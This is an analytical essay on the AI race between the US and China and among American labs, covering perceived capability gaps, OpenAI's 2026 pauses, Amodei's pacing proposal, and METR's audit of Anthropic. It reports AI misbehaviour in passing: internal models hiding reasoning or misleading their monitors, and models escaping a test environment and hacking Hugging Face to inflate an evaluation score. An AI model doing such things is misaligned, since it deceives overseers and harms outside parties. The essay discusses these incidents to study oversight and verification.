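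Delaying releases is a different policy, under which companies would keep building stronger models at the usual rate but test them for longer before selling them. According to ChinaTalk, this would preserve the true gap and might widen it, since Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy. It would also distort measurements of the gap. If American companies held each model back for six more months, a public gap of seven months could shrink to about one while the gap between the best models in the laboratories stayed the same. China would appear to be catching up very quickly in the public rankings, and American politicians might abandon the policy because of that false impression.

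### How China sees American AI

Chinese industry leaders have been fairly candid about being behind the United States. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and thought catching up in three to five years was realistic.

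The satirical Chinese blog FuneralAI was equally sober after the summer's successes. In a post that ChinaTalk translated as *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, it conceded that China was behind and that people could argue only about whether the gap was six months or four. The post borrows Mao's language of protracted war to describe a strategy in which companies that publish their models gradually surround those that don't. The strategy's targets are closed companies, and its allies include Nvidia and Microsoft, which had signed an open letter supporting open models, but an American reader could mistake it for a plan of conquest.

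China's leaders want faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but they also call for control of the risks. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system and ideology. He named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make software flaws easier to find and turn into weapons. His fear about capability is well founded, since the American and British test found that the leading American models could take full control in almost half the cases. No test of the models can show whether Washington intends to use them against China.

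Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July drew opposite readings. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk noticed that Xi began with the Dartmouth workshop, the 1956 American meeting that founded the field, and thought this looked like an olive branch to the United States. *The Wall Street Journal* described Xi in its headline as taking "a swipe at U.S. dominance". The speech supports both readings, because Xi praised openness and also appealed to developing countries that both powers are courting. He also said that AI must always remain under human control, as American advocates of restraint do.

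Some Chinese officials and experts interpret American calls to slow down as containment. That is an accurate description of Amodei's proposal for pacing, since he writes that a key part of it is to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". But it would be a mistake to conclude that his fear of accidents is a pretext, because a person can sincerely want both safety and an American lead.

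Trump has likewise read Chinese proposals for restraint as attempts to stop American progress. He also distrusts calls for restraint at home. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September, Trump called the campaign a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. A few weeks later the two governments agreed to a channel for AI incidents, but the agreement did not require either to change its view of the other's motives.

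Both suspicions have some logic. A country that is behind gains if the leader slows down alone, and a country that is ahead gains from an agreement that keeps the current ranking in place. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to propose the same restraint it would propose if it were sincere. By Kydd's reasoning, an offer would be better evidence of intentions if it required the government making it to give something up. For example, Washington could offer to relax some chip rules in return for matching limits on training, or Beijing could offer to admit inspectors to a Chinese company first.

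### Errors and disagreements

A judgement about the gap can be shown to be wrong only if it names something measurable, as Elon Musk's did. According to Mint, he predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed the original Fable 5 by 4 November. Musk's prediction was at least two months too late on this measure, though he could still be right about cybersecurity.

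Bessent's remark that China's chipmakers are probably many years behind went further than his evidence supported. Mint reports that Beijing has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to push companies towards Chinese chips, so the low orders he mentioned mainly reflect government policy. He may still be right. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's next AI chip at 2 quadrillion operations a second at low precision, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's latest.

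Trump's claim that the lead is "at least a year" is wrong if he meant released models, because no public measure in the table comes close to that. If he was counting models that American companies have not released, outsiders cannot refute him, but ChinaTalk's estimate, which allows for those models, is still only about nine months. Exaggerating the lead could make Washington too relaxed about Chinese progress. It could also make pacing look less risky, although Trump has not drawn that conclusion.

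Beliefs about intentions are much harder to classify. The Diplomat claimed in 2023 that China had little interest in overtaking the United States. That looks wrong today, but it may have been accurate at the time, since governments can change their aims. Rendall and colleagues still argue that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence. Trump, whom they quote as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", evidently assumes that every serious competitor is racing. China's spending on chips and models fits both views. Historians learned what Soviet officials had believed about American germ weapons only after the Soviet Union collapsed and some of its scientists and papers became available. Nobody outside Beijing has comparable evidence about Xi's plans for AI.

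## Observation: how AI companies judge each other

A lawsuit has already revealed what OpenAI's founders believed about their main competitor, while historians may wait decades to learn what Beijing believed about American AI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, and both sides then made public some of the founders' early emails.

### What OpenAI's founders thought of DeepMind

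DeepMind is a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk they shared his worry that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let him do the same.

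OpenAI's founders had good reason to think DeepMind was ahead. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. But Musk was wrong about how long the lead would last. In December 2018 he gave OpenAI a zero percent chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google had to catch up. His forecast is hard to score, though, because OpenAI did change. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

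DeepMind's aims are harder to establish. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence from Google, partly because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. This fits poorly with a plan to rule the world through Google, though someone who distrusted Hassabis could suspect he wanted control for himself. Musk also had reasons to stress the threat, since he was approving higher pay for recruits in 2016 and arguing in 2018 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year.

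OpenAI and DeepMind had no agreement to slow down in those years, so the emails are evidence about ordinary rivalry. The same kind of distrust has continued and has helped create more competitors. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they say they left to build a company that put safety first, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, but if several companies each think they are the most responsible, at most one can be right.

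### What competitors can see

A company can subscribe to a competitor's models and test them. It can also read job advertisements, interview the competitor's staff for jobs and follow news of computing contracts.

| Evidence | What a competitor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | How well they do on almost any test | How much stronger the internal models are |
| Hiring | Which skills the company wants | What recruits work on after they arrive |
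| Computing contracts | Roughly how much computing power the company will have | How much of it goes to training and how much to serving customers |
| Published results | That the company can do a particular thing | How much time, computing power and human help it needed |

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have internal models far stronger than the ones they have released. Axios reported this in November 2026 after speaking to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some insiders wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Axios's sources also said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Even a company's own staff can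 therefore misjudge its models, and competitors have much less information.

Mathematical proofs provide some evidence that outsiders can check. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of problems. A proof lets a company demonstrate an unreleased model's ability without letting outsiders use it. But it does not show how many attempts failed, or whether the model is equally good at designing experiments or breaking into networks.

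A competitor that counted only releases would have missed three Anthropic models in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. In August, Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it did not intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that staff still used it "heavily" for coding and generating data. The existence of Models 3 and 4 became public in November, when METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of the company.

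These hidden models changed estimates of how fast AI was improving. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. With the internal models included, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Each month, an observer who assumed the old pace would miss an amount of progress that used to take 0.9 months, which adds up to 5.4 months in half a year.

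Inside information can also mislead. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But METR estimated that the company's overall progress was only about twice as fast as before. A competitor that heard the first figure from a new recruit and mistook it for the speedup in Anthropic's research would be far too alarmed.

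### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced several pauses in 2026. Altman said the company had paused model training after its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). On 18 August, after finding that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*).

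These pauses delayed OpenAI, but they are only moderate evidence that it would keep an agreement to slow down. Each followed an accident or a worrying test result, when even a company that cared little about safety would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop. Competitors also had to take OpenAI's word for the pauses, since a data centre's electricity use would not show which training had stopped.

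Anthropic did not join the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days earlier Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. The two companies were judging different models, and Anthropic may have thought its own were safer, but OpenAI could have seen the decision as a rival taking advantage of its restraint.

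Anthropic had already lost business that year by resisting some military uses of its models on safety grounds. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but Anthropic's managers could still have concluded that a competitor would step in whenever they held back.

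### Amodei's plan and the responses

In September 2026 Dario Amodei gave two reasons for pacing AI development. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that more capable models with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed that each frontier company admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek wider agreements, including with China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, whatever its competitors did.

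*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on the company part of the plan. Companies would have to assess the risks of advanced models, submit the models to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. They would also have to obey a limit on how fast AI improves itself and meet safety requirements before advancing further. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

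Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Freedom Bunker reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company put the general release of new frontier models on hold. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

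The delay is better evidence of restraint than a pause after an accident, but Anthropic could keep improving and using the models it already had. Competitors also did not know when it had meant to start. A company whose chips had arrived late could announce the same delay and attribute it to caution. Someone with access to the training schedule and chip deliveries could tell whether the delay was deliberate.

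Altman agreed with the September essay and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk, who now runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that this statement did not endorse any specific policy. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. None of these statements committed a company to a particular rate of progress.

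Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*). Withholding would reduce misuse by customers but worsen misperception. A company that had slowed its research and one that was hiding its results would both release less, so competitors would lose their best source of evidence.

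Google kept releasing models, putting out four frontier versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. Critics contrasted these releases with Amodei's call for restraint. The releases are weak evidence that Hassabis was insincere, since Google may have finished much of the training before September and Amodei's plan does not ban releases. A competitor would need to know what Google was training in November to find out whether it had changed its pace.

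### Safety, marketing or a closed club

Many observers doubted Amodei's motives. Alberto reports interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share offering to a sincere proposal that did not go nearly far enough. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the proposed rules, so the incumbents would write them and shut out newcomers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article published before the September essay, had warned of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes regulation to protect itself.

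The marketing explanation makes some sense, because a company that calls its technology dangerously powerful also tells investors that it works. But postponing a model and holding back releases are expensive ways to advertise. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI also put off its share offering beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work, although it may have had other reasons for the delay.

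The exclusion argument is stronger against costly audits and paperwork than against the speed limit. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would most affect companies that rely heavily on their own models for research, including Anthropic. Alberto also points out that Amodei called for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it. A proposal can be sincere and still benefit the company that makes it, so competitors would learn more from whether Anthropic accepts rules that burden it more than other companies.

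Some politicians thought Amodei asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. They could conclude that his plan would let the race continue without suspecting him of deceit.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work in a company's offices, with badges and company laptops. Amodei wants them to report incidents, check that the company follows its own safety practices, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The White House Accord's auditors could do similar work, but they report to the audited company's own board. An embedded evaluator could confirm that Anthropic had postponed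 a training run, which no competitor can confirm from outside.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that evaluators have so far had less access than employees because the companies need to protect their intellectual property. This is the same conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, and it affects even honest companies.

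The terms of a review determine how much outsiders can learn from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report. They read only the internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if the company had suppressed the review, readers would not have known about it unless somebody had announced it in advance.

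METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, went much deeper. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff reviewed scores for unreleased models, training data and computing figures, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to their models. The assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, but it is the best example so far of what close access can correct.

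Anthropic's public August report said that AI had made the company's research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less certain, with a central estimate of just under twice as fast and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

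| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Public August report | Less than 2 times |
| Private August report | Just under 2 times, plausibly more |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 times |
| METR's estimate from benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

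The figure 1.97 is just under 2, so Anthropic's public statement of "less than 2" may have matched its best estimate. It misled readers by leaving out how close to 2 that estimate was and how uncertain. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats dramatic acceleration as a reason for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

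Outside readers still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but not what that evidence was. It acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

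Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is reasonable for the methods behind the acceleration, but the redactions also help Anthropic keep its lead, and nobody outside the company can tell which redactions served which purpose. An evaluator that all the companies trusted could at least judge whether each redaction was necessary.

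The correction also came late. METR published it on 5 November, 12 weeks after the August report, and Anthropic had finished two more models by then. It was not reassuring either, because access can correct a company's false belief and still leave it more worried. A competitor that learns its rival is moving twice as fast as before may hurry, as the race models suggest when rivals are close.

### What OpenAI's loss figures reveal

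OpenAI took a different approach to disclosure on 22 November, when it published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its pretraining losses. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity is a more intuitive form of the same measure. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own code. METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown instead. Competitors can infer that OpenAI has found something better than building larger models in the usual way, but they cannot tell whether the improvement came from new algorithms, better data or both.

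OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration is measured in loss, which no simple formula converts into the ability to do a job. Later training also changes what a model can do, so OpenAI's models are not necessarily becoming useful seven times faster. Anthropic's acceleration of about two comes from benchmark scores, so a reader who compared the two numbers directly would wrongly conclude that OpenAI was speeding up more than three times as much.

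Altman called the disclosure the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field could agree on common limits (Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026)). A limit on loss would need a common test, because competitors cannot run their models on OpenAI's private code. An independent evaluator could score every company's models on a secret collection of text, which would allow comparison without revealing how anyone trained them. A company could still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning while staying within the limit.

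### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors that jointly postpone their next models could seem to be limiting supply, as the members of Green and Porter's cartel did. Good intentions may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

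Lawfare argues that real and perceived legal uncertainty discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quotes a leading company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The offer resembles the preferences of a player in the stag hunt. But the company could make the offer without meaning it, and might have trouble arranging the pause even if it were sincere.

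Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. He is right about steps a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators, and companies can probably share many safety methods with little risk. Exchanging plans for future models is riskier, because competitors could use them to avoid competing. An evaluator that reported only whether each company had kept a published commitment would reduce that risk, though the companies might still need government approval to agree on the commitment.

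If the law deters executives from discussing their training plans privately with competitors, they have to reassure them through essays and social media posts, which investors, customers and politicians also read. A competitor then has to guess which audience a promise was meant for.

### How company rivalry differs from state rivalry

Staff move between AI companies much more freely than officials move between rival governments. They bring knowledge of methods and safety practices, and sometimes messages. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that other companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. Thezvi suspects that some candidates cite a practice mainly to please Anthropic, which would give the other companies a false idea of its importance.

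Former employees can also spread an outdated or one-sided picture. People who leave because they distrust a company's leaders are likely to describe it less favourably than those who stay, and their knowledge is soon out of date when a company finishes a new model every month or two. Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI well in 2020, but they can infer little from that about what OpenAI is training now.

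Courts can force companies to produce documents, as they did in Musk's case, but no court could order the Chinese government to hand over Xi's papers. Thezvi has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. But legal disclosure is usually slow. The public read Musk's 2016 email about DeepMind eight years after he wrote it, far too late to correct a mistake that could have affected OpenAI's plans. Executives may also put less in writing if they expect lawsuits.

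Investors give companies a more direct reason to exaggerate than governments have. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A competitor may overestimate the companies if it believes their claims about growth, or miss a danger if it believes their assurances about safety.

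Securities law limits this to some extent, since a company that misleads investors in a share offering can face lawsuits and penalties. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Competitors have more reason to trust that statement than a social media post, though they still cannot learn from it how strong those future models will be.
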